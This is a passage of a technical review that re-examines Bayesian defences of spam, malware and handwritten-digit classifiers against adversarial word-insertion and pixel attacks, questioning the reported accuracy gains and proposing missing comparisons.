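The last column shows the additional share of spam that reaches the inbox under attack. The attack leaves legitimate mail alone, so all of the lost accuracy comes from spam. The additional share is therefore the loss in accuracy divided by 0.394, the fraction of the collection that is spam. For logistic regression, the attack got another 63% of all spam past the filter. Including spam the filter already missed, the total was between 63% and 81%. A filter that stopped nothing would have an accuracy of 0.606 on this collection, so 0.681 is not much better than having no filter.

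### Accuracy with five posterior samples

The group then trained a logistic regression and a network with two hidden layers using SGLD, and classified each email by averaging the predictions of five posterior samples. It also retrained the undefended versions with variants of stochastic gradient descent, which changed their scores.

| Classifier | Undefended, clean mail | Undefended, attacked mail | Robustified, attacked mail |
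|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.931 ± 0.007 | 0.705 ± 0.009 | 0.946 ± 0.003 |
| Neural network | 0.937 ± 0.005 | 0.636 ± 0.009 | 0.960 ± 0.002 |

On attacked mail, the defence raised accuracy by 0.241 for logistic regression and by 0.324 for the network. Even if every remaining error were a missed spam message, the defended logistic regression would stop 86% of the altered spam and the defended network 90%. The undefended network let through at least 76% of it.

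More surprisingly, both robustified classifiers did better on attacked mail than the undefended ones did on clean mail, by 0.015 and 0.023. These margins are small compared with the effect of ordinary training choices. The network's clean accuracy rose from 0.905 in the first table to 0.937 in the second, which the group attributes to a change of optimiser. That gain of 0.032 is larger than either margin. The new optimiser also lowered the undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0.764 to 0.636, which made the defence look better by comparison. A more carefully tuned point estimate might match the robustified classifiers on clean mail, where the random forest already scored 0.946.

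The figures after the ± sign are also hard to interpret. The group describes them as standard deviations over the ten splits. But if each split held out a fifth of the emails, about 920, chance alone would make an accuracy near 0.95 vary by roughly 0.007 between test sets, well above the stated 0.003 and 0.002. The figures may instead be standard errors of the ten-split mean, which would be about a third as large as the standard deviations. In that case, assuming the two columns are independent, the margin is about two standard errors for logistic regression and about four for the network, so the logistic regression margin could be partly luck.

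### What the group trained on and attacked

The group's account does not make clear whether it trained the robustified filters on any attacked mail. The general algorithm uses an equal mix of clean and attacked examples, which suggests that the group did. For discrete data such as words, the version in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* allows the defender to generate the attacked examples by simulating the spammer's decision. But for spam the group dropped the noisy gradient attack and kept only the uncertainty about the weights. This could mean that it trained only on clean mail, or that half of the training mail contained word changes from a fixed, noiseless attack.

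The results for logistic regression favour the second reading. Averaging over a symmetric posterior doesn't change a logistic filter's decisions, so a filter trained with SGLD on clean mail should classify nearly all messages as a point estimate does and score near 0.705 under attack. Most of the spammer's changes should have worked even if he had computed them against a different logistic filter trained on the same clean mail. It is hard to see how the accuracy could have reached 0.946 unless attacked mail entered the training set. This argument doesn't apply to the network.

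It is also unclear which classifier the spammer attacked. The group says it attacked the clean test set after training, using the same procedure as for the undefended classifiers. Gallego Alcalá writes that the attacks follow once "the models to be defended" are trained. Neither description establishes whether the group recomputed the attack against the five-sample average or reused messages that had fooled the undefended filter. The public code might answer both questions, but the group's 2020 preprint cites its two repositories for other experiments, one on malware and one on digits, and *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* links to no repositories.

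Testing a defended filter on messages altered to fool the undefended one could make a weak defence look strong. Suppose an undefended logistic filter gives a spam message a score of 3, and the two best good words have weights of −2.5 and −2. Inserting both lowers the score to −1.5 and the spam probability to 0.18. The defender then trains on such messages until both weights rise to 0. If the spammer resends the same altered message, its score is 3 and its spam probability is 0.95, so the defence appears to work. But if two other words have weights of −1.6 and −1.5, a spammer who studies the new filter can insert those instead. This lowers the score to −0.1 and the probability to 0.475, and the message gets through.

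The accuracy scores also give some indirect evidence on this point. If a spammer ranks his options by the filter's own probabilities and may leave a message unchanged, the filter would also have caught the original of any altered message it catches. Under a recomputed attack, a classifier's accuracy on attacked mail therefore cannot exceed its accuracy on clean mail, although the spammer's noisy ranking weakens this bound slightly. To score 0.946 on attacked mail, the robustified logistic regression would have to score at least as high on clean mail, where the ordinarily trained version scores 0.931. Such a gain is possible if the defence also regularises the filter, as the group believes. If the group reused old messages, the robustified filter could have reached 0.946 without any improvement on clean mail.

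### Comparisons missing from the experiment

The experiment may have changed both the training data and the way the filter makes predictions. To separate their effects, the group would have needed to test four versions of each classifier on both clean and attacked mail. The table below shows which of those results the group reported, assuming the training data included attacked mail.

| Training mail | Prediction | Logistic regression, clean / attacked | Neural network, clean / attacked |
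|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Point estimate | 0.931 / 0.705 | 0.937 / 0.636 |
| Clean only | Average of five | not reported | not reported |
| Clean and attacked | Point estimate | not reported | not reported |
| Clean and attacked | Average of five | not reported / 0.946 | not reported / 0.960 |

The most important missing result is the third row, a point estimate trained on attacked mail. This is ordinary adversarial training with word changes instead of pixel changes, and it needs one set of weights rather than five. If it also scored about 0.946 and 0.960 under attack, averaging would have added no measurable benefit. The symmetry argument makes this likely for logistic regression, but the published figures don't show whether it is also likely for the network.

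The second row would show the effect of averaging alone. SGLD on clean mail requires no guess about what the spammer will do, so if this version scored well, the defence might also work against unanticipated attacks. A good score that came only from training on two-word changes might not carry over to a spammer who changes four words, or who misspells words so that they no longer match the dictionary.

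The robustified classifiers' accuracy on clean mail is also missing. Legitimate messages are the same in both tests, so the errors on them have an upper limit. If every remaining error were a blocked legitimate message, logistic regression would be blocking 8.9% of legitimate mail and the network 6.6%. The errors on unaltered spam have no such limit, because a filter that had learned to recognise traces of the attack could stop altered spam and still miss some of the original messages. Separate error rates for spam and legitimate mail would have helped, since most users mind losing a real message more than seeing an unwanted one.

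With almost no extra work, the group could also have reported the accuracy of a single posterior sample alongside that of the average of all five. A single sample has been through the same noisy training on the same mail, so any difference between the two scores would be due to averaging alone.

### Inferring the original message instead

The group has another defence for binary features, which leaves training unchanged and tries to undo the attack when a message arrives. If the defender knew the original message $x$ behind the received message $x'$, she could classify $x$ instead. She doesn't know it, so she draws $N$ plausible originals and averages the classifier's predictions for them:

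$$p(y \mid x') \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x_n), \qquad x_n \sim p(x \mid x').$$

This is an average over inputs, whereas the predictive average is over weights. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* introduces the method, called AB-ACRA. "ACRA" refers to the group's earlier use of adversarial risk analysis for classification, and "AB" to approximate Bayesian computation, the sampling technique the new method adds. The earlier method required a model of how the features are distributed within each class, such as the one in naive Bayes. AB-ACRA works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including a random forest, which cannot use SGLD because it has no gradient with respect to its weights.

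The difficult part is drawing from $p(x \mid x')$, because the defender can simulate an attack forwards but has no direct way to run it backwards. She solves this by trial and error:

1. Draw a message $x$ from a model of clean mail, fitted to the training data.
2. Draw its class from the classifier's probabilities for $x$.
3. If the class is legitimate, leave the message alone. If it is spam, draw a guess at the spammer's aims and beliefs, and find the altered message he would then send.
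4. Keep $x$ if the result is identical to the received message $x'$, and otherwise discard it and start again.

The probability of drawing and keeping a given $x$ is $p(x)\,p(x' \mid x)$, which is proportional to $p(x \mid x')$ by Bayes' theorem. The kept messages are therefore exact draws from the distribution she wants.

Suppose an email contains the word "meeting" and the filter gives it a spam probability of 0.3. The email may be unaltered, or a spammer may have added "meeting" to it. The model of clean mail generates the received email with probability 0.001 and the same email without "meeting" with probability 0.002. The filter gives the shorter version a spam probability of 0.9, and the defender thinks a spammer who started from it would add "meeting" 80% of the time. A spammer who started from the longer version would always change it, so it arrives unaltered only if it is legitimate.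 The probability that the email started as the longer version and arrived unaltered is 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007. The probability that it started as the shorter version and a spammer added "meeting" is 0.002 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.00144. The shorter version therefore has about a 67% chance of being the original, so the average spam probability is 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.70, and the filter stops the email.

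The example also shows a small flaw in the formula. All the surviving messages without "meeting" were drawn as spam, and all those with it were drawn as legitimate, so the exact probability of spam under the defender's assumptions is 0.67. The formula gives 0.70 because it uses $p(y \mid x)$ for each survivor and leaves out the information that the match with $x'$ gives about the class. Averaging the classes drawn in step 2 would correct this without extra computation.

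### The malware experiment

The group tested AB-ACRA on Windows programs, half harmless and half malware (trojans, adware or viruses). Each program had 76 binary features, such as whether its code contained a particular instruction or call to the operating system. The classifier was a four-class logistic regression with an L1 penalty. In a preliminary test on a single split, its accuracy was 69% on clean data and 53%, 51%, 45% and 42% when the attacker could change up to one, two, three and four features, respectively.

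In the main comparison, the attacker could change one feature. Over ten random splits, the undefended classifier's accuracy was 0.68 on clean data and 0.52 under attack. AB-ACRA raised accuracy under attack to 0.66. Labelling every program harmless would give an accuracy of about 0.50, so the attack removed nearly all of the classifier's advantage over that baseline, and the defence restored most of it. Unlike the robustified spam filters, AB-ACRA did not exceed the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean data.

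The group also tried a simpler defence that treats every input one change away from the received one as an equally likely original. This scored 0.52, the same as no defence, so averaging over nearby inputs didn't help by itself, and the benefit came from the model of the attacker. That model was unusually good because the defender described the attacker's aims and probability estimates with narrow Beta distributions centred on their true values. Where the attacker's true estimate was 0.5, the distribution had a standard deviation of about 0.09. A real defender would have to guess the centre, and the experiment doesn't measure how quickly accuracy falls when she guesses wrong.

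AB-ACRA's results on the spam data provide a rough comparison with the SGLD defence. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* reports that, under the two-word attack, AB-ACRA raised logistic regression's accuracy from 0.681 to 0.917, recovering about 95% of the loss. Naive Bayes rose from 0.774 to 0.924, above its clean accuracy of 0.891. The random forest rose from 0.663 to 0.820, and the neural network only from 0.764 to 0.811. The robustified versions did better, with 0.946 for logistic regression and 0.960 for the network, although their undefended counterparts used different optimisers. For logistic regression, a good model of the spammer could therefore recover nearly all the lost accuracy without averaging over weights or training on attacked mail.

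### Why AB-ACRA is too slow for images

Exact matches are rare when a message has many features, so the group relaxes step 4. It compares only the most informative features, 12 for malware and 11 for spam, and accepts an original if the simulated result is within a set tolerance of the received input. This is the approximate part of approximate Bayesian computation. In the malware experiment, five accepted samples were enough to beat the undefended classifier, and adding more soon stopped improving accuracy. A tighter tolerance gave better accuracy but took longer. The comparison also discards information, since an accepted spam original can differ from the received email in any of the other 43 words. This may be one reason why the network and the random forest recovered so little accuracy.

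Even with the shortcut, the method can take a lot of computation. For spam, the group used 20 accepted samples per email and a tolerance of one feature. If the 11 features behaved like independent coin flips, about one draw in 171 would pass, so 20 samples would take around 3,400 draws. About 39% of those would be spam, and the defender must compare up to 1,486 altered versions of each, for a total of up to about two million versions per incoming email. Real word patterns are far from uniform, so the true number may be much smaller, but a robustified filter needs only five evaluations.

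The method does not work well for images. A digit image in the group's experiments has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, which allows about $10^{1888}$ different images. A random draw will almost never match the received image, and a tolerance loose enough to accept some draws would also accept images of other digits. A short list of informative features is also harder to find, because no dozen pixels identify a digit the way a dozen words can identify spam. The defender would also need a model that generates realistic images, and would have to repeat the search for every image she receives.

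Training against simulated attacks avoids the search because it only runs the attack forwards, from a known original to an altered input. However, it is less flexible than AB-ACRA. If spammers change their methods, the defender has to train all five sets of weights again, whereas with AB-ACRA she can revise her model of the attacker and apply it to the next email.

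## The regularising effect and what could explain it

Both robustified spam filters did better on attacked mail than the undefended filters did on clean mail. Gallego Alcalá writes that this is "likely" because the presence of an adversary "has a regularizing effect", which can improve a classifier's original accuracy as well as its robustness. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* gives the same reason for the robustified filters' gain without a qualifier, though it uses "likely" in an earlier passage on naive Bayes. Rios Insua and colleagues credit the idea to Goodfellow and his co-authors.

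The claim rests on comparing a robustified filter tested on attacked mail with an undefended filter tested on clean mail, so the difference could come from the filters or from the mail. If regularisation were the cause, robustified filters should also be more accurate than undefended ones on clean mail, but the group did not report the robustified filters' accuracy on clean mail.

At least five explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

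| Explanation | Predicted accuracy of the robustified filter on clean mail | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The prior and the injected noise regularise the weights | Higher than the undefended filter's, even without attacked mail in training | Train one SGLD sample on clean mail only |
| Training on attacked mail adds a penalty on the weights | Higher, even with a single set of weights | Train a point estimate on clean and attacked mail |
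| Averaging lowers the variance of the predictions | Higher, and above that of each posterior sample | Compare the average with its five members |
| The attack leaves a trace that gives spam away | No higher, and possibly lower | Test the existing filter on clean mail |
| The optimiser changed | Higher, by as much as for an undefended filter with the same settings | Repeat ordinary training with the same settings |

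If the trace does not contribute to the effect, the robustified filters should score at least as well on clean mail as on attacked mail. Scores on clean mail close to the undefended filters' 0.931 and 0.937 would suggest that it does contribute.

### The penalty in attacked training data

The penalty that adversarial training puts on a linear classifier's weights depends on the attack. Code the classes as $y = \pm 1$ and define the margin of an example as $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. If an attacker may move every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the margin changes by

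$$y\, w \cdot \delta \;\ge\; -\sum_j |w_j|\,|\delta_j| \;\ge\; -\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The attacker reaches this lower limit by choosing $\delta_j = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, so the worst attack subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the weights from every margin.

A classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and constant −0.5 gives a positive example with features (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) a margin of 0.7. Its weights have an L1 norm of 3.5, so an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can lower the margin to 0.35. A second classifier with weights (1, 0, 0.25) and constant 0 gives the example the same margin, but its L1 norm is 1.25, so the same attacker can lower the margin only to 0.575. Both classifiers have a loss of 0.40 on the clean example. On the attacked example their losses are 0.53 and 0.45, so the second classifier has the lower loss under adversarial training.

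Gradient descent produces this preference through a small pull on each weight. With $m'$ for the attacked margin and $\eta$ for the learning rate, one step changes weight $j$ by

$$\eta\,\sigma(-m')\,\big(y x_j - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\big).$$

The term $y x_j$ fits the example, and the other term moves the weight towards zero.

A spammer who inserts words creates a different penalty. Suppose he may add one word to a spam message with score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where a positive score means spam. He picks the absent word with the most negative weight, or leaves the message alone if no absent word has a negative weight. The attacked score is

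$$s' = s(x) - \max\Big(0,\; \max_{i:\,x_i = 0} (-w_i)\Big).$$

Here the penalty applies to one weight at a time. Suppose a spam message has a score of 2 and lacks the words "meeting", "regards" and "thanks", whose weights are −1.8, −1.0 and −0.4. The spammer inserts "meeting", which lowers the score to 0.2 and the spam probability from 0.88 to 0.55. The defender then trains on the altered message with its true label. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the weight of every word in the message by $0.5 \times \sigma(-0.2) = 0.225$, so the weight of "meeting" goes from −1.8 to −1.575. If further steps raise it above −1.0, the spammer switches to "regards", and training starts to raise that weight. Legitimate messages that contain "meeting" lower its weight again, so it settles where the two effects balance.

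The filter's evidence of legitimacy ends up spread over several moderately negative weights instead of a few extreme ones. In the spam experiment, the two-word attack also lets the spammer remove words, so the penalty covers the largest positive weights too. If the message above contained "free" with a weight of 1.5, the spammer would insert "meeting" and remove "free", lowering the score to −1.3.

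In their 2020 preprint, Gallego and colleagues also add an explicit penalty to the loss they describe for large differentiable models. One term is the difference between a classifier's scores for the clean and the attacked version of an input, $|f_\beta(x) - f_\beta(x')|$. For a linear spam filter and a single inserted word, this difference is exactly $|w_i|$, so the term pulls that word's weight towards zero, whether the weight is positive or negative. Another term, which they call a regulariser, encourages the model to treat clean and attacked inputs as equally probable. The training updates in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* and in the thesis contain neither term.

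### What the prior, the averaging and the optimiser could add

For logistic regression, a regulariser has little overfitting to correct. If three quarters of the collection went into training, as in the group's earlier spam experiment, the filter learned its 55 weights from about 3,450 emails. By a standard approximation, estimating $d$ weights from $N$ examples by maximum likelihood raises the average loss on new data by about $d/2N$ over the best possible weights, and this increase is about 0.008 here. A filter with 93% accuracy might have an average loss of around 0.2, so even perfect regularisation would remove only a few per cent of it. Raising accuracy from 0.931 to 0.946 requires removing more than a fifth of the errors. The approximation is rough when some words are rare, and loss is not the same as accuracy, but the gap between a few per cent and a fifth is large.

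The group's own baseline supports this, because the undefended logistic regression in its first spam test already had an L1 penalty, and a prior in the SGLD update would regularise the weights in much the same way. The robustified filter may not even have had a prior, since Gallego Alcalá's update includes it but the update in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* leaves it out.

The group's other candidate explanation is averaging. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* notes that Bayesian averaging improves the predictions of flexible models on new data, and suggests that it also improves robustness. But logistic regression is not very flexible, and averaging over a roughly symmetric posterior hardly changes its decisions.

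Averaging can help a neural network more, because separate training runs can produce networks that make different mistakes. If five networks each misclassified 6% of emails, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would misclassify 0.2%. In practice the mistakes overlap heavily, because some emails are hard for every network. Even so, averaging could conceivably account for the drop from 6.3% to 4.0% in the network's error.

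The choice of optimiser also matters more for the network than for the logistic regression. The loss of a logistic regression with an L1 or L2 penalty has no local minima other than the global one, so any optimiser that runs for long enough should reach nearly the same filter. The clean scores of 0.928 and 0.931 under two optimisers are consistent with this. For the network, the earlier change of optimiser alone raised clean accuracy by more than the 0.023 that needs explaining. Using SGLD changed the optimiser again, and the robustified network may also have trained for a different number of steps.

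### A trace of the attack

Only spam is altered in these experiments, so any sign of tampering identifies a message as spam. Suppose "meeting" appears in 20% of legitimate messages and 2% of spam. In a naive Bayes filter, its presence changes the spam score by $\ln(0.02/0.20) = -2.3$, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. If the spammer adds the word to every spam message that lacks it, and the defender trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked spam messages, the word appears in 51% of the training spam. Its presence then changes the score by $\ln(0.51/0.20) = +0.94$, which makes it evidence of spam.

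The absence of "meeting" also changes from evidence of spam to evidence of legitimate mail. After training on clean mail, a missing "meeting" adds $\ln(0.98/0.80) = 0.20$ to the score, and after the mixed training it subtracts 0.49. This helps the filter with the 80% of legitimate messages that lack the word, but it also makes unaltered spam harder to catch, because nearly all of it lacks the word too. A clean spam message that used to score 0.5 would now score about −0.2 and reach the inbox. Such a filter could do better on attacked mail than the original did on clean mail, and still do worse than the original on clean spam.

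The best evidence that something like this happened comes from the group's earlier work on naive Bayes. Naveiro and colleagues defended a naive Bayes spam filter with ACRA, which allows for a spammer's changes only when a message arrives. In the version of this experiment that Rios Insua and colleagues report, the defended filter scored 0.919 on mail with one inserted word, and the undefended filter scored 0.886 on clean mail. Naveiro and colleagues also cite the regularising effect here. But they trained the filter only on clean mail, so attacked mail cannot have regularised what it learned.

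Naveiro and colleagues give a more convincing reason in the same discussion. In their model, the spammer loses little by inserting a word compared with what he gains when a message gets through, so he rarely leaves spam unaltered. The defended filter therefore treats a message that looks like unaltered spam as probably legitimate, since a spammer would have disguised it. Suppose the undefended filter assigns a message a joint probability of 0.003 with spam and 0.001 with legitimate mail, so the probability that it is spam is 0.75. If a spammer would leave such a message unaltered only 5% of the time, and would never turn another spam message into it, the joint probability with spam falls to 0.00015 and the probability that the message is spam falls to 0.13.

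The error rates are consistent with this account. Rios Insua and colleagues report that the defended filter blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. They print 68% for the undefended filter, but that cannot be right, because its accuracy would then be about 0.51. A rate of 6.8% fits the reported accuracy. The share of missed spam fell only from 19% to 17.7%. If 6.8% is correct, about 85% of the improvement came from legitimate messages that the filter no longer blocked. Accuracy also fell as the defender's knowledge of the spammer became less precise, as one would expect if the filter benefited from that knowledge. On clean mail, the same defence would probably reduce accuracy, because it would let undisguised spam through. The related AB-ACRA defence showed no such gain on malware.

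Image classifiers can show the same pattern. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The network was then much more accurate on FGSM test images than on clean ones. They call this label leaking. A label has leaked, they say, if the network correctly classifies an image when the attack used its true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack did not.

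A linear classifier with two classes shows how an attack can reveal the label. FGSM adds the pattern $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to every image of the positive class and $+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to every image of the negative class, so the sign of the pattern reveals the label. A network's gradient varies from image to image, but Kurakin and his co-authors believe that a single step is still simple and predictable enough for the network to recognise. They found that the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the true label or when it took many steps. They advise against testing robustness with FGSM based on the true label, and suggest using the network's predicted label instead.

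*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this. In its experiments, accuracy was higher on one-step attacked images than on clean ones even when the attack did not use the true labels. In networks trained on one-step attacks, a small step in the attack direction sometimes reduced the loss slightly instead of raising it. On this view, label leaking is a natural result of training on one-step attacks, whatever label the attack uses.

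The effect can also be too small to notice. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The classifier's error rate was higher on attacked digits than on clean ones at every attack strength they list.

The spam attack in principle reveals more about a message's class, since it alters only one class. But the filter can exploit this trace only if the spammer keeps leaving it. A spammer who recomputes his attack will compare all his options and choose another word, whereas FGSM takes its step without checking the result. A large effect from the trace would therefore suggest that the group reused messages altered to fool the undefended filter, which its description does not rule out. A tester could remove the filter's advantage by inserting the same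 words into legitimate messages.

For logistic regression, the trace seems the most likely of the five explanations, because the other four can account for little of the gain. Chance may also have contributed. For the network, averaging, the optimiser, the penalty and the trace could each explain the result.

### When adversarial training raises clean accuracy

Experiments, mostly on small datasets, support the claim that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Miyato and colleagues in which test accuracy rose, but in their own ImageNet experiments it fell slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6% for the standard network and from 78.7% to 78.1% for a deeper one.

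Their explanation is that a regulariser raises training error but narrows the gap between training and test error. A model trained on few labelled examples has a wide gap, so regularising it lowers its test error overall. The best ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their training images, so the added training error outweighed the narrower gap.

The penalty on linear classifiers leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a defender trains only on attacked inputs whose features vary by about 1 around zero. Under the update for weight $j$, a weight at zero stays there unless the average of $y x_j$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. This average counts examples more heavily when the classifier fits them poorly. A feature unrelated to the class still has a small average by chance, typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples. With 100 examples this is 0.1, so training with $\varepsilon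 = 0.1$ discards many accidental patterns. With a million examples it is 0.001, and the same training mostly discards features with a weak but real connection to the class. A large photograph classifier isn't linear, so this is only a guide to how it behaves.

Adversarial training also did not replace ordinary regularisation on ImageNet. When Kurakin and colleagues reduced weight decay (the L2 penalty), accuracy dropped on both clean and attacked images. Removing dropout and label smoothing, two other common regularisers, lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points but raised it on attacked images by 1 to 1.5.

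The loss of clean accuracy can be much larger. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) compares several versions of adversarial training on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Every training batch contained both clean and attacked images. Clean accuracy was 73.3% after ordinary training and 65.8% after training with standard FGSM. The best adversarial method, which adds information about the attack's target to the training labels, reached 69.4%.

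The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. The ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues, which lost less than one point, resisted only one-step attacks. At the largest attack strength they tested, it classified 73.9% of images correctly under a one-step attack and 1.5% under a many-step version. They also tried training on many-step attacks, but this reduced clean accuracy significantly and did not make the network robust. Some researchers claim that Bayesian networks avoid this trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

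## Image classifiers sampled on attacked training data

The Madrid group also tested its defence on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. This experiment resolves two doubts left by the spam results, because attacked images certainly entered the training data and the group compared its defence with adversarial training of a point estimate. The group's method, called ARA training below, uses SGLD to train the weights on a mixture of clean and randomly attacked images.

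### The digit experiment

The group trained on 50,000 images and tested on 10,000 others. The network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), 50 hidden units and 10 outputs, for a total of 39,760 adjustable numbers. Gallego Alcalá trained it for five passes through the data in batches of 32, or about 7,800 updates. He used a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.5, which carries part of each step into the next. He reports that the undefended network classified 99% of clean digits correctly.

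He then used FGSM and PGD at increasing strength to attack three versions of the network, one undefended, one adversarially trained and one with ARA training. The results are security evaluation curves, which plot accuracy against attack strength.

FGSM cut the undefended network's accuracy to around 50% at the highest attack strength. ARA training made the network substantially more robust to both attacks, especially at higher strengths. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is only about half a percentage point. But Gallego Alcalá mentions no repeated training runs, so the curves do not show how much the results vary with the random seed.

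The strongest FGSM attack in the experiment was also fairly mild. The undefended network misclassified only half of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for the undefended digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues. The largest image changes tested were probably smaller than those other researchers use, so ARA training's advantage might shrink or disappear with larger changes.

The PGD test differed from FGSM in the kind of limit it placed on the attacker. FGSM may move every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. Gallego Alcalá's PGD had an L1 limit, which caps the sum of all the changes and lets the attacker spend the whole allowance on a few pixels. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the largest possible shift in the score is

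$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| \quad \text{for a limit of } \varepsilon \text{ per pixel}, \qquad B \max_j |w_j| \quad \text{for a total limit of } B.$$

A network can resist one of these attacks and be vulnerable to the other. ARA training simulated attacks that change all pixels at once, so its good result under the L1 limit is some evidence that the defence also works against attacks the defender did not simulate.

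### Random attacks on the training images

The attack that ARA training simulates is a form of SGLD in which the image moves and the weights stay fixed. If each step used the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the run were long, the images would tend towards a density proportional to

$$e^{L(\beta, x, y)} = \frac{1}{p(y \mid x, \beta)}.$$

An image whose true class gets a probability of 0.01 would then be 99 times as likely to appear as one whose true class gets 0.99. Gallego Alcalá describes the aim as sampling from regions where the loss is high.

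But this density is at least 1 everywhere, so its integral over unlimited pixel values is infinite and it does not define a proper distribution. A long run would drift away to images that no longer show a digit. Taking the sign of the gradient does not fix this. The formula has no projection, so the attacked image stays near its original only because the attack stops after a few steps.

The number of steps therefore determines how strong the attack is. After $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon$, the harmful movement of a pixel is at most $T\varepsilon$, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon T}$. In a linear model with $D$ pixels and weights of equal size, the harmful movement shifts the score by

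$$\frac{T\varepsilon D}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon T D}} = \sqrt{\frac{T\varepsilon D}{2}}$$

times as much as the noise typically does. With 784 pixels and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this ratio is about 2 for one step and 6.3 for ten. Longer attacks change the image more, and a larger share of their effect on the score comes from the gradient.

Drawing the number of steps at random produces attacks of many strengths. If the number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, about 5% of the images receive no steps and stay unchanged, while 8% receive six or more. A random step size spreads the strengths further. A network trained on FGSM images with one fixed $\varepsilon$ learns from only one attack strength, and it may do poorly against stronger attacks. This could explain why the advantage of ARA training grew along the curves. The explanation does not involve the posterior, so a defender could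 train one ordinary network on the same random attacks.

### Tying attacked images to their originals

The loss in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* has four terms, two of which compare each clean image $x$ with its attacked version $x'$. One compares their scores and the other compares their probability densities, although a classifier does not obviously define a density over images.

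The density comes from reading the scores in a different way. Let $f_\beta(x)_j$ be the score of class $j$, and define

$$p(x, y \mid \beta) = \frac{e^{f_\beta(x)_y}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad p(x \mid \beta) = \frac{\sum_j e^{f_\beta(x)_j}}{Z(\beta)}.$$

The constant $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities of all images and classes sum to one. Dividing the left-hand formula by the right-hand one gives the softmax, so the classifier's predictions don't change. But the overall size of the scores, which the softmax ignores, now measures how probable the image is. Such models are called energy-based, and the energy of an image is $-\log \sum_j e^{f_\beta(x)_j}$. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025) traces this interpretation of ordinary classifiers to Grathwohl and colleagues in 2019.

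Nobody can compute $Z(\beta)$, because it is a sum over every possible image. The group's loss avoids it by using only the difference between two log densities:

$$\log p(x \mid \beta) - \log p(x' \mid \beta) = \log \sum_j e^{f_\beta(x)_j} - \log \sum_j e^{f_\beta(x')_j}.$$

Both densities contain the same $Z(\beta)$, which depends on the weights but not the image, so it cancels. The network's scores for the two images are enough to compute the difference and its gradient.

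Suppose a three-class network gives a clean image the scores 6, 1 and 0, and its attacked version the scores 2, 3 and 0. The first class is the true one, and its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.26. The log of the summed exponentials of the scores falls from 6.01 to 3.35, so the gap in log density is 2.66. Training can close this gap by raising the scores of the attacked image, lowering those of the clean one, or both.

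The group measured this gap between clean and attacked test images for all three networks.

| Network | Energy gap | Ratio between the densities |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.204 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial training | 1.763 | 5.8 |
| ARA training | 0.070 | 1.07 |

The right-hand column is the exponential of the gap. For the undefended network, the typical densities of clean and attacked images differ by a factor of about nine. Adversarial training narrows the gap somewhat, even though its loss has no term for the gap, and ARA training almost removes it.

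That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the training loss penalises the gap directly. Even the term for the scores would have closed it. If no class score differs by more than $d$ between the two images, then

$$\sum_j e^{f_\beta(x')_j} \le e^{d} \sum_j e^{f_\beta(x)_j},$$

and the same holds with the images exchanged. The gap in log density therefore cannot exceed $d$, and any network that gives both images nearly the same scores also gives them nearly the same density.

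A small gap also doesn't imply a correct prediction. If the scores are 5 and 0 for the clean image and 0 and 5 for the attacked one, the gap is zero, yet the attack has reversed the decision. Small scores can also make the gap small. Dividing all the scores in the three-class example by 20 shrinks the gap from 2.66 to 0.04, which is lower than the ARA network's gap, but the example network still misclassifies the attacked image. The accuracy curves are much better evidence of robustness than the energy gaps.

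The term for the scores is more likely to affect accuracy, because it regularises the weights heavily. In a two-class linear model, FGSM changes the score by exactly $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, so the term is an L1 penalty to which every training example contributes equally. Unlike the penalty in ordinary adversarial training, it does not shrink once the classifier is confident about an example. With a weight of 1 in the loss, 50,000 images and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the total penalty is $5{,}000 \sum_j |w_j|$, while a Laplace prior of scale 1 would contribute only $\sum_j |w_j|$. A network isn't linear, but the comparison suggests that this term regularises the 2020 defence much more than any prior does.

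Training the network until both kinds of image have the same density also stops a defender from using an unusual $p(x \mid \beta)$ as a sign that an image may have been altered.

Other energy-based classifiers learn the density itself, and so cannot ignore $Z(\beta)$. The gradient of its logarithm is

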